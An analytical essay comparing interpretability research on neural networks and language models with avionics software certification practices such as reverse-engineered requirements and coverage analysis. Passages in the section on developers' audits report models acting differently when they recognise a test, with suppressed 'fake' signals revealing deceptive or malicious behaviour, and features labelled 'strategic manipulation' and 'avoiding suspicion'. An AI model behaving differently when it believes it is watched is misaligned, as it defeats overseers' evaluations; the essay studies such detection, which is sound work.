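An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself, the "Texas" features became less active, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. They had settled the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the description to fit the results.

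These tests work well near the intervention but poorly further away. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. When they made the same change in the local replacement and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew rapidly over further layers. The case studies make the graphs look more accurate than these figures do, because the researchers usually tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

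The gaps are largest where the answer depends mainly on attention. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It does not show how the model selected 1945, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Similarly, the reconstructed thrust reverser requirement accurately described which bit the software read, but not why.

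The method also failed on a request for password-stealing code in scrambled capitals, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This is a problem for using the method in safety work, since people trying to misuse a model write unusual prompts on purpose.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They had no fixed criterion for satisfying insight, so the estimate is their own impression, and their published examples are all successes. Still, they disclose more about failure than the FAA study, which includes only reconstruction projects that gained approval. Outsiders can also try the method on models with public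 weights, using the code that accompanied Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Training networks that are easier to describe

Researchers can also change how a model is trained, instead of developing better tools for finished models. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero at every training step, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. This is like enforcing a coding standard while software is being written, which is no longer possible for old avionics code. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

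They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with every other component held at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

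The researchers could describe all 12 components and 9 connections of the quotation mark circuit. An early layer produces two signals. The first is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find where the string opened and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network predicts next. This description is specific enough for a programmer to turn into working code.

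Their analysis of nested lists also exposed faults. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. The researchers reasoned that a very long nested list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused errors in the complete model, and the long list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could tell that these were errors because the rules of Python define the right answer. Verocel's engineers found many software faults in much the same way, by working out what the code did and noticing a case it didn't handle.

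Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The circuits for more complex tasks still included components that served several purposes.

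They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training "bridges", which translate internal values between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. The effect was weaker in a second example, on whether a line should end with a colon. If bridges worked reliably, a team could reconstruct the design in the readable sparse model and use it for the model in service. The team would then have to show that the two models compute alike, and two examples are weak evidence of that.

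*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continued this work at the level of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. DO-178 calls for links between requirements and code at a comparable level of detail, and existing methods cannot provide such links for ordinary language models.

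### Do feature labels only restate the activations?

Most descriptions of large models depend on short labels for features, such as "Texas" or "security bypass". According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the standard method is to run the model on a large body of text, collect a feature's activations, and generate an explanation from them, usually with another language model. A label made this way starts as a summary of activations, much like the requirements that merely restate code, which the FAA study forbids. To be more than a summary, it has to help people predict how the feature will behave on inputs that weren't used to write it.

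Researchers have three main ways to check.

| Test | Procedure | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Another language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activity on new text | The label is too vague or describes the wrong thing |
| Generation | A language model writes new text that should activate the feature, and the tester measures whether it does | The label covers cases in which the feature is silent |
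| Steering | The tester amplifies the feature and checks whether the model's output changes as the label suggests | The feature has a different effect from the one the label implies |

*SAGE* (2025) uses the first two tests. It counts a generated sentence as a success if the feature's activity reaches at least half its maximum in the original examples. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds steering, and compares the resulting text with text produced by amplifying two random features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also scores its labels on both input and output. These are fair tests in the avionics sense, because a label can fail them.

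Existing labels predict feature activity moderately well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used simulation to score the existing labels for features of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, and found an average correlation of 0.43 between predicted and real activity, where 0 means a label has no predictive value and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Labels from a model trained for the purpose could score higher, so part of the shortfall comes from how people write labels rather than from the features themselves. A certification reviewer would still send back low-level requirements that predicted the code this loosely.

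Even a label that passes can be wrong about what the feature is for. In their study of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that, from ordinary text, seemed to represent sums ending in 5. It actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They discovered the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which showed how the feature behaves across the whole task. A tester using the wrong label would expect the feature to be active on 27 + 18, but it would be inactive. The two labels might be hard to tell apart in ordinary text, where sums are rare.

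The correct label also fits the architecture. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, one from each number. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs on those two sums have a positive total. Its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so it must be active on at least one of them. No feature can therefore single out the sums equal to 5 in one step, and the network needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits. This gave the analysts an independent reason to expect such features, but most topics have no similar theory to check a label against. Ameisen and colleagues remark that mistakes must be much more common in labelling features for dozens of shades of refusal.

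Anthropic researchers took a different approach to labelling in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, connects internal directions to words by their average effect on later output. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> would alter h<sub>final,t′</sub>, and E is the average over positions and a thousand prompts. Applying J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then the model's output weights to the model's internal values on a new prompt gives a ranked list of words that those values tend to make the model produce.

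The researchers fixed the lens's mapping from values to words before they saw the new prompt, so they couldn't adjust it to suit that prompt. The words describe the activations on that prompt in terms of behaviour, because the calculation measures effects on the output. In one test, the model was told to count to five and introspect, and the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. However, those effects are averages, so they may not hold in a particular context. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, at least in its basic form. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A reviewer would get a list of words from the lens, but no explanation of what the model does with each one.

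Of all these results, the bracket prediction satisfies the avionics rule best. The researchers used their description to construct inputs that nobody had tried, and correctly predicted how the model would fail on them. Labels that predict activity on more text from the same source pass an easier test. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its labels as "brief interpretability anchors" and not as definitive names for circuits, which is about as much as the evidence for most of them supports.

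### How developers use the findings

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, a report on its abilities and safety tests. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 introduced audits based on mechanistic interpretability. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and other methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as sabotage and deception.

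These assessments are more like finding a fault than writing a design. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a dictionary that Anthropic trained on the model's activations about two thirds of the way through its layers. Analysts looked for features that had contributed to a particular action, and found some with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An active feature with such a label gives them a reason to investigate, which they can do without knowing how the rest of the model works.

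The findings can also change how an assessor interprets other tests. The July 2026 study found internal signs, such as the words "fake" and "fictional", that a model was processing a scenario as a test. Suppressing them sometimes brought out new malicious behaviour. The website All Things How reports that Anthropic did something similar before releasing one of its models and found a larger increase in deceptive behaviour than with earlier models. The company said the issue needed more work and did not fully resolve it before release. An avionics team in that position would have an open problem report, which DO-178 would at least require it to record and justify before approval. No such rule applies to system cards, although Anthropic did disclose the finding.

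### When the weights change

A developer usually trains a base model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and may later release updates. Each round changes the weights. Analysts would like to keep using the same dictionary, because training a new one takes a lot of computation, and some evidence suggests they often can. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares a dictionary trained on the base version of a language model with one trained on its instruction-following version. Inserting either one into the instruction-following model had nearly the same effect on its performance at five of the six depths tested, and the two differed clearly only at the deepest.

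However, an average can hide a change in the one feature that matters. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made a similar comparison on Google's Gemma model and found that dictionaries from the base model and dictionaries adapted to the chat model had similar overall error. But the adapted dictionaries were better at reconstructing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Their reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true direction, compared with 0.86 for the base dictionaries (angles of about 11 and 31 degrees). Further training had presumably strengthened or altered that direction, since one purpose of such training is to teach a model what to refuse.

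Even if the old dictionary's features still rebuild the new model's internal values, the connections between them may have changed, and labels written for the old model may no longer fit. The July 2026 study found that further training changes what the lens picks up. Words for concern or empathy appeared while the model was still processing a user's message, more than they did in the base version. Even a little training can make a description wrong, as it did with the sorting network that Lindner and colleagues compressed.

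Avionics engineers can follow trace links from a changed line of code to the affected parts of the description, but nobody can do this for a neural network after further training. A developer could instead save the labels, the predicted effects of each intervention and the inputs expected to make the old model fail, then test them all on the new version. If suppressing "Dallas" no longer weakened "Texas", the developer would know that this part of the description was out of date. The old tests would not reveal anything that the new training had added.

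## Where the statement of intended behaviour comes from

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the network it explains, so a feature label could pass all of them and still describe something the model's developers never wanted. Avionics engineers have the same problem with old code, and Romanski and colleagues give several examples of what can go wrong when nothing outside the code records its intended behaviour.

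### What an engineer cannot learn from the code

The Ada run-time library that Verocel reconstructed for the Boeing 787 includes mathematical functions such as sine and cosine. Computers calculate these with approximate formulas, so most answers are very slightly off. An engineer who has the code can measure the error, but can't tell from the measurement how much error is acceptable. Verocel wrote in a paper on the project that engineers can usually deduce a function's requirements from the software and its documentation, but that they could not deduce a precision requirement for these functions.

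The acceptable error depends on the program that uses the result. Suppose a navigation program multiplies a cosine by the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, to work out a position. An error of 0.0000001 in the cosine moves the position by 64 cm, while an error of 0.001 moves it by more than 6 km. The cosine function's code is the same whichever program calls it, so the code alone doesn't show how much error is acceptable. If the engineer wrote down the measured error as the requirement, the function would pass however inaccurate it was. Verocel gave its paper to the FAA but kept it out of the published study, and the study does not explain how the company chose the acceptable error.

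The purpose of a whole function can be just as uncertain. Romanski and colleagues distinguish the "real" intent of a system from the "perceived" intent that engineers reconstruct, and accept that several sets of requirements may fit the same source code when no higher-level documents survive. Engineers fill the gaps with assumptions that depend on their knowledge and experience. Two teams will probably agree about a simple system because it needs few assumptions, but they are more likely to differ over a complex one.

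A function might return the last valid altitude whenever the sensor stops sending data. The designers may have wanted a steady display during brief dropouts, or a programmer may have written this as a stopgap and meant to add a failure warning later. Both explanations fit the code, but a tester who accepts the stopgap as a requirement will never ask for the warning. Romanski and colleagues note that programmers sometimes leave cases unfinished, expecting to return to them. Not all of them mark the place with a comment.

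An engineer who knows the system well can make the opposite mistake and write down what the code should do without noticing that it does something else. That can be useful if a reviewer then compares the description with the code, because the mismatch reveals the fault.

The study's most alarming example is a system that opened a door by sending a pulse to the latch and then a pulse to the actuator. Its developers later rebuilt it with a faster computer and a smaller, more sensitive latch. The old latch had been heavy enough to stay open for a moment after its pulse, but the new one closed before the door could move. The programmer discovered this in testing and fixed it by adding a delay loop to hold the latch open for longer, but nobody told the subject matter expert. The extra current heated the wire to the latch and created a fire hazard.

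The original requirement did not specify how long the latch should stay open, so the delay was a derived requirement, and the safety assessors should have seen it. They could have asked about the wire, which does not appear in the code. The developers had treated the delay as a requirement for making the latch work. An engineer could describe the loop accurately and explain that the latch must stay open until the door moves. That explanation makes the delay look like a detail of the original requirement, so the engineer might link it there and stop.

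### How a team supplies the intent

A team should start with documents that describe the behaviour independently of the code. For the Ada library, the main source was the language manual. For the two programmable chips that Verocel worked on, engineers obtained the specifications of every device the chips connected, which gave the wiring details and communication protocols. They could then check a reconstructed requirement against the connected device's specification. A specification for a similar system can also help, if the team finds out where the two systems differ.

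Documents rarely cover everything, so the team also needs experts in both the system and the code, who notice different faults. For example, a linked list is a chain of records that each hold a value and the addresses of the neighbouring records. If a programmer reorders the items within each record, code that refers to the items by name will still work, but a function that assumes the next record's address comes first may fail. An autopilot expert would probably never look at this, while a programmer who knows the list thoroughly may not know whether the autopilot is holding the right altitude.

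The system expert can help only if the team writes the high-level requirements in terms the expert understands. HR1.7 is not written that way. An expert on thrust reversers cannot judge a requirement about bit 7 of address 2F33 until somebody explains what the bit means.

For the cosine function, engineers might use a problem report to ask an expert how much error the calling programs can accept, and the expert's answer would become the precision requirement. An auditor could then see that the figure came from a named person who gave reasons for it, not from a measurement of the code.

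The team also sends the safety assessors its derived requirements and any later changes to them. Many will be harmless. For example, an operating system function that expects a task may check that the caller hasn't passed it some other kind of object. Other checks have effects outside the software. If a check responds to an error by resetting the computer, a cockpit display might go blank, and a programmer can't judge whether a blank display is safer than a wrong one.

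### When the experts are missing or mistaken

CAST's worry about missing experts was realistic, because even a project that starts with experts can lose them. On the chip project, the customer had planned to write the requirements first, but other teams needed a working prototype quickly. Verocel found the requirements it received inadequate, and the customer asked it to write the low-level ones from the code and other available information. The customer's expert was very useful at the start but left partway through, and the replacement knew the system less well. Other experts knew the system as a whole but did not fully understand some of the platform's behaviour.

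By then, Verocel's engineers had learned enough about the platform to suggest changes to it, and the study concludes that their knowledge made up for the loss. It probably did to some extent, since the engineers had the device specifications and caught the timing fault. But someone who learns a platform from its design may assume that its oddities were intended. It would be safer to question the experts and record their answers before they leave.

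Even with experts available, people may accept what the code does because it works. Romanski and colleagues fear that a developer will document the behaviour of working software and link it to the system requirements, and that a reviewer will then take the links as proof that the behaviour is correct. They want reviewers to check whether the system requirements and other documents contain enough information to support each high-level requirement, and to reject any requirement without that support.

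Verocel's design standard comes close to the reasoning the study warns against. For low-level requirements that depend on the target computer, it notes that the existing software has already been shown to work on that computer. This is a fair reason to think the code and the computer are compatible, but it does not show that the code's behaviour was intended, since the door software also worked once the programmer had added the delay.

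### Who could play these parts for a network

Nobody chose a neural network's individual weights, so nobody starts out as its code expert. Interpretability researchers could become experts, as Verocel's engineers did with the chips, but studying the network would only teach them what it does. The intended behaviour would have to come from documents and from experts in the task, and some tasks have much better references than others.

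Arithmetic fully defines the intended behaviour of the modular addition network, so anyone can check its answers without consulting the people who trained it. Python's rules were nearly as good a standard for Gao and colleagues.

Collision avoidance can also have a detailed reference. Engineers can calculate a large table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of distance, direction and speed, then train a small network to reproduce it in less memory. The table existed before the network, so they can compare the two at every entry. Between entries they need another rule, for instance that the network's advice must match at least one of the neighbouring entries. The comparison would not reveal bad advice in the table, and the people who calculated the table remain responsible for that advice.

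A physical law is usually a weaker reference, because it rules out some wrong answers without identifying the right one. If a network estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to stop, its estimate should increase with touchdown speed, other things being equal. A tester can check this without any measurements, but a network that always underestimates the distance by a third could pass.

For tasks such as recognising obstacles in camera images, the reference is mostly a collection of examples. Aravantinos and Diehl argue in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that engineers can write high-level requirements for such a network but generally cannot refine them into low-level ones. If engineers could divide the task into well-specified parts, they could program the parts themselves and would not need a network. The paper attributes this to the kinds of task people give to networks,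 not to networks as such. That fits the modular addition network, since a programmer could easily have written its trigonometric method in advance.

They propose replacing low-level requirements and a software architecture with the information that the training software needs to produce the network, namely the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. This information is enough to produce the network, just as low-level requirements are enough to write code from. But a low-level requirement also gives a reviewer a reason for a particular piece of code, and a reviewer can't work out what the weights ought to be by looking at a million labelled photographs.

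The labels record intended behaviour one example at a time. A person who marks the runway in a photograph has decided the correct answer for that photograph, much as an expert does for the behaviour described in a problem report. But if the same people label the training and test photographs and regularly mistake taxiways for runways, the network can learn the mistake and still pass the test.

Choosing the photographs also involves decisions about intent. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a requirement to recognise obstacles "in urban context", and ask whether a highway within a city's limits counts as urban. Whoever collects the data has to decide, and this decision ought to reach the safety assessors as a derived requirement would. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper, and one reviewer found its proposals too rough, but the argument about low-level requirements does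 not depend on those proposals.

Their argument also concerns requirements written before training. A trained network may divide the task in a useful way that engineers had failed to find, and an analyst might recover that division. But nobody intended it, so an expert could judge only whether it leads to the right results.

### Language models and published behaviour specifications

People ask a general-purpose language model for poems, tax advice and computer programs, and only some of its answers can be checked against an outside reference. For much of the rest, the nearest thing to a requirements document is a behaviour specification, in which a developer sets out how its models should act. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These documents cover, among other things, how a model should handle conflicting instructions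 and what it should refuse to do.

A behaviour specification can be a source of intent, because people can write it without deriving it from the weights. If a developer has written that its models must not deceive users, analysts who find that a deception feature contributed to an answer have grounds to report a fault. Without that statement, they could report only that the feature was active.

A specification still leaves a lot open. It may require a model to help with legitimate security work and refuse to help criminals, but a locksmith and a burglar can type the same question about the same lock. It may require the model to be accurate about medicine, but a doctor has to say whether a particular dose is right. Such principles also usually omit an acceptable error rate. Measuring how often a model refuses harmless questions does not determine how often it may do so, just as measuring the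 error in a cosine routine does not determine how much error is acceptable.

A behaviour specification also describes how a model should behave, so it can support high-level requirements at most. An instruction to be honest, for example, does not determine which features a model should have or how they should be connected.

The specification may not always be independent of the model. Suppose a developer notices its model adding a warning to every answer about medicines, decides that this is acceptable and writes it into the specification. The new rule was then partly reverse engineered from the model, so the model's compliance with it proves little. This may be a sensible way to develop a specification, just as prototyping can be for software. But an auditor would need dated versions and a reason for each change to know which rules were written before the model showed the behaviour they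 describe.

Derived requirements raise a further problem, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one system with its own safety assessment. For example, nobody specified that Gao and colleagues' model should count brackets by averaging. An analyst who finds such behaviour in a commercial model can tell the developer, but the consequences depend on what customers use the model for. An Ada library does not belong to any one system either, but each company that puts it in an aircraft has to assess the system around it. A company that builds a medical product on a language model could do the same if the model's developer passed on the finding.

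### Several explanations for one network

Even if analysts know the right answer for every input, they may not be able to determine how a network reaches it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on simple logical functions and listed all the explanations they could find. One function was exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A programmer could calculate it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two formulas agree on all four pairs of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

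The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every remaining piece that still gave the right answers. They found 85, then tried to interpret each unit in each circuit as a logical operation. Suppose a unit's output is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If the analyst counts anything above 0.3 as "true", the unit means "at least one input is 1", but with a cut-off of 0.7 it means "both inputs are 1". An interpretation must also be consistent with the units further on, which rules out some choices. Each circuit still had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

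They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and looking for units that might hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the formula, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the two outputs. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 matches that passed perfectly, with some for each formula.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for formulas from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

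It is not clear what this implies for language models, which are much larger but also perform far more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell until they reached four functions, then levelled off. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

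The circuit figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the complete network may not rely on a circuit that works alone. Some of the 85 circuits might fail the stricter test that Gao and colleagues used, in which they removed the circuit and measured the damage. But the 159 matches had already passed a test that involved altering the network, so stricter testing seems unlikely to leave only one explanation.

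Avionics engineers who reconstruct several sets of requirements for one program can agree that the thrust reverser code reads bit 7 and sets an output. They disagree about what the code is for, but one fact about the aircraft's wiring can settle the question. With the exclusive-or network, the disagreement is about how it works, since everyone knows what it is for. Every candidate formula fits the list of right answers equally well, and no expert can say which one the designers meant, because the designers did not choose one.

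Certification does not obviously require a unique explanation. Two companies could write different low-level requirements for the same code, and a certifier could accept both sets if each agreed with the code and the high-level requirements. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They cite an earlier dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a misleading account of how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing in part that their method's explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

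That reply is reasonable as long as people use the explanation only on inputs where they have tested it. Rival explanations that agree on every tested input may differ on a new one, and a safety argument would often depend on untested inputs. This hardly matters for the exclusive-or network, which has only four clean inputs. For a larger network, analysts could look for inputs on which the rival explanations disagree and run the network on them. Each run would eliminate at least one explanation.

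Choosing the simplest explanation is a less reliable way to decide. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states, with a justification for any part left out. An analyst who favoured one of the 85 circuits would then also have to explain what the rest of the network was doing.

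## Accounting for every part: traceability, coverage and unintended functions

Avionics engineers already work under a rule much like the one Méloux and colleagues favour. They have to account for every line of code, including lines that seem unrelated to the function under review, because an unexplained line may do something nobody wants. Trace links show which lines have no requirement, and coverage measurements show which lines the tests never ran. Both checks work best when somebody wrote the requirements without looking at the code.

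### Sufficient, necessary and correct

Romanski and colleagues recommend that a reviewer ask three questions about any two neighbouring layers, and they offer the made-up word SUNECO as a reminder.

| Is the lower layer... | What the reviewer looks for | Example in source code |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient? | Something the upper layer requires and the lower layer lacks | An interface allows red, green and amber, but the code handles only red and green |
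| necessary? | Something in the lower layer that the upper layer does not call for | Debugging code that a programmer forgot to remove |
| correct? | A mistake in the translation between the two | A loop that runs from 1 to 10 over slots numbered 0 to 9 |

Requirements written from the code would leave out amber too, so the code would look sufficient unless the reviewer also read the interface specification. Romanski and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which the aircraft needs an amber caution light but the interface too has only red and green. Then only an expert can notice the omission, and they suggest making the expert formally responsible for checking that nothing is missing. They think a good expert would see it immediately. That is plausible for three colours, but one missing function among several hundred is much harder to notice.

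The debugging example concerns the opposite fault. Programmers looking for a bug often add code that prints or stores the program's internal values. They normally mark this code so that the compiler can leave it out of the final version, but sometimes they forget. A leftover call to a printing function is easy to spot, but a few lines that copy altitudes into a table look much like the rest of the program.

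In ordinary development, a reviewer would find no requirement for the table and would treat those lines as dead code, which the program does not need and the programmer should remove. In reconstruction, the engineer may write a low-level requirement that the function store the last 50 altitudes, and perhaps a high-level requirement above it. Once a tester confirms that the table holds 50 altitudes, those lines no longer look like dead code.

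Romanski and colleagues are somewhat reassured that such code records the program's state without changing it, and that programmers often leave a comment beside it. But recording takes processor time and memory, and if the programmer never checked for the end of the table, the code could overwrite whatever comes after the table.

The study's policy of writing a low-level requirement for every robustness check makes unwanted code harder to spot. An engineer who finds code without a requirement writes one, whether the code is a useful check or a forgotten table. The difference is noticed only if somebody asks why the code is there.

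Whether a function is necessary can also depend on the aircraft. A mathematics library may include a tangent function that one aircraft's software uses and another's never calls. The function is necessary on the first aircraft and extraneous on the second, although the code is identical.

### Measuring what the tests leave out

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for engineers and certifiers, states that one purpose of verification is to make sure that software performs its intended functions and no unintended ones. Ordinary tests are poor at finding unintended functions because a tester who works from the requirements has no reason to try something they do not mention.

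Structural coverage analysis uses this limitation. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code they exercised. If the tests did not exercise some part, the requirements or the tests do not account for it. On the programmable chips that Verocel worked on, engineers ran all the tests from one script to get the results, then ran them again to measure coverage.

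DO-178 sets a stricter measure at each level from C upwards:

- At level C the tests must execute every statement (statement coverage).
- At level B every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, must also come out both true and false (decision coverage).
- At level A the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

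Suppose that ground spoilers, the panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after landing to reduce lift, should deploy if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. This decision has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways. Four of these combinations are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should rise |
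|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Test 1 alone executes the statement that raises the spoilers, which is enough for statement coverage. Tests 1 and 4 together give decision coverage. If the programmer reversed the spin check, so that the code treats stationary wheels as spinning, tests 1 and 4 still pass. Test 3 fails, because the code raises the spoilers on an armed aircraft in flight. MC/DC requires test 3, because tests 1 and 3 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether the wheels are spinning. Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the arming switch.

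NASA's software engineering handbook recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) where testing every combination of conditions is impractical. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, but 11 tests are usually enough for MC/DC.

Code can have full coverage and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer left out a pair of brackets, so that the code raises the spoilers if they are armed and there is weight on the wheels, or if the wheels are spinning. All four tests pass and MC/DC is complete, but the spoilers would rise whenever the wheels were spinning, even if they were not armed. A test that differed from test 2 only in the arming switch would have exposed the fault. Hayhurst and her co-authors explain that the industry relies on coverage partly because nobody has found an objective measure of software quality, and they describe coverage as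 one measure of how complete the testing is.

When tests leave some code uncovered, the applicant has to find out why. NASA's handbook and Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, give the same four explanations.

| Why the tests missed the code | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| It does something essential, but there is no requirement for it | Adds the requirement and tests for it |
| There is a requirement, but no test for it | Adds the test |
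| It is dead or extraneous code | Removes it |
| It is deactivated code, meant only for other configurations | Shows that it cannot run by accident in this one |

These responses make coverage useful for finding unintended functions, since the percentage alone shows little about what the uncovered code does. The measurement can also be wrong. Researchers working for the FAA ran a prototype set of test programs on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three.

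### Why reconstruction weakens the check

Suppose the spoiler code also contains a branch, left over from a test in the hangar, that raises the spoilers whenever a maintenance flag is set. If the requirements were written before the code, none of them mentions the flag, so no test sets it. Coverage analysis then shows that the tests never ran the branch, and somebody has to decide whether to remove it.

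An engineer who reconstructs the requirements will find the branch and may write a requirement that the spoilers shall rise when the flag is set. The tester then writes a test that sets the flag, and the spoilers rise. The applicant now has a requirement, a passing test and complete coverage for a function that could raise the spoilers in flight.

If engineers write a requirement for each piece of code and testers write a test for each requirement, the tests will exercise nearly all the code. Uncovered code then means that somebody forgot a test, and coverage analysis will seldom expose a missing requirement or dead code. It did find about 4% of the serious problems in Verocel's records, but the study does not report how many of those involved unwanted code.

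Requirements that describe purpose would restore some of the check. A tester who works from "the spoilers shall rise on landing when armed" has no reason to set a maintenance flag. The study's rule against restating the code therefore protects coverage analysis as well as the tests, though Romanski and colleagues discuss it only for the tests. Treating the maintenance branch as a derived requirement also offers protection, because the safety assessors will then see it.

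### Where the links break in a network

For ordinary code, a trace can be as simple as a comment above a function with its requirement number. Aravantinos and Diehl explain that the link doesn't prove anything by itself, but writing it forces an engineer to think about why the code exists. A function that the engineer can't link to a requirement may be unwanted, and a requirement without code may have been forgotten.

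In a neural network, the part that people wrote is easy to trace. An engineer can link the code for each layer to a description of the architecture, and the file of weights to the version of the dataset that produced it. Engineers can't trace individual weights this way. Aravantinos and Diehl consider having the training software record which examples most influenced each weight. They reject the idea because a reviewer who knows that a particular photograph strongly influenced a weight still doesn't know what the weight is for.

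Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel reach the same conclusion in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). They also consider treating the weights as a parameter data item. This is DO-178C's term for a separate file of values, such as a configuration table, that changes how software behaves without changing its code. If the weights were treated this way, the standard would require the applicant to verify all the behaviour the file produces. Verifying all of it is practical for a small table, but they judge it impossible for a large network.

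Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing other things instead, including the choice of training data. A requirement to recognise obstacles in a city applies equally to every photograph taken in a city, so linking the two doesn't justify including any particular photograph. They therefore add a layer that divides the city into situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each photograph to one of them. The division is too coarse if too many photographs belong to one situation and too fine if too few do, but they leave open how many is too many. A conference reviewer objected that the scheme gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

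Aravantinos and Diehl also propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Developers usually reach a final network by trying a design, testing it and changing it. They would link each version to the previous one and to a score, so that a reviewer could check that every change was an improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. They suggest making developers start from an approved list of simple networks and limiting the size of each change, but doubt this would be practical.

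Records like these would help an investigator after an accident and make it harder to lose track of which data produced which network. But they only describe how the network was produced. If version 12 learned to treat a certain company's logo as a runway marking, and no test photograph contained the logo, the score would still improve and every link would be intact. The two proposals help assess whether the data was sufficient, but they can't show that everything the network learned was necessary.

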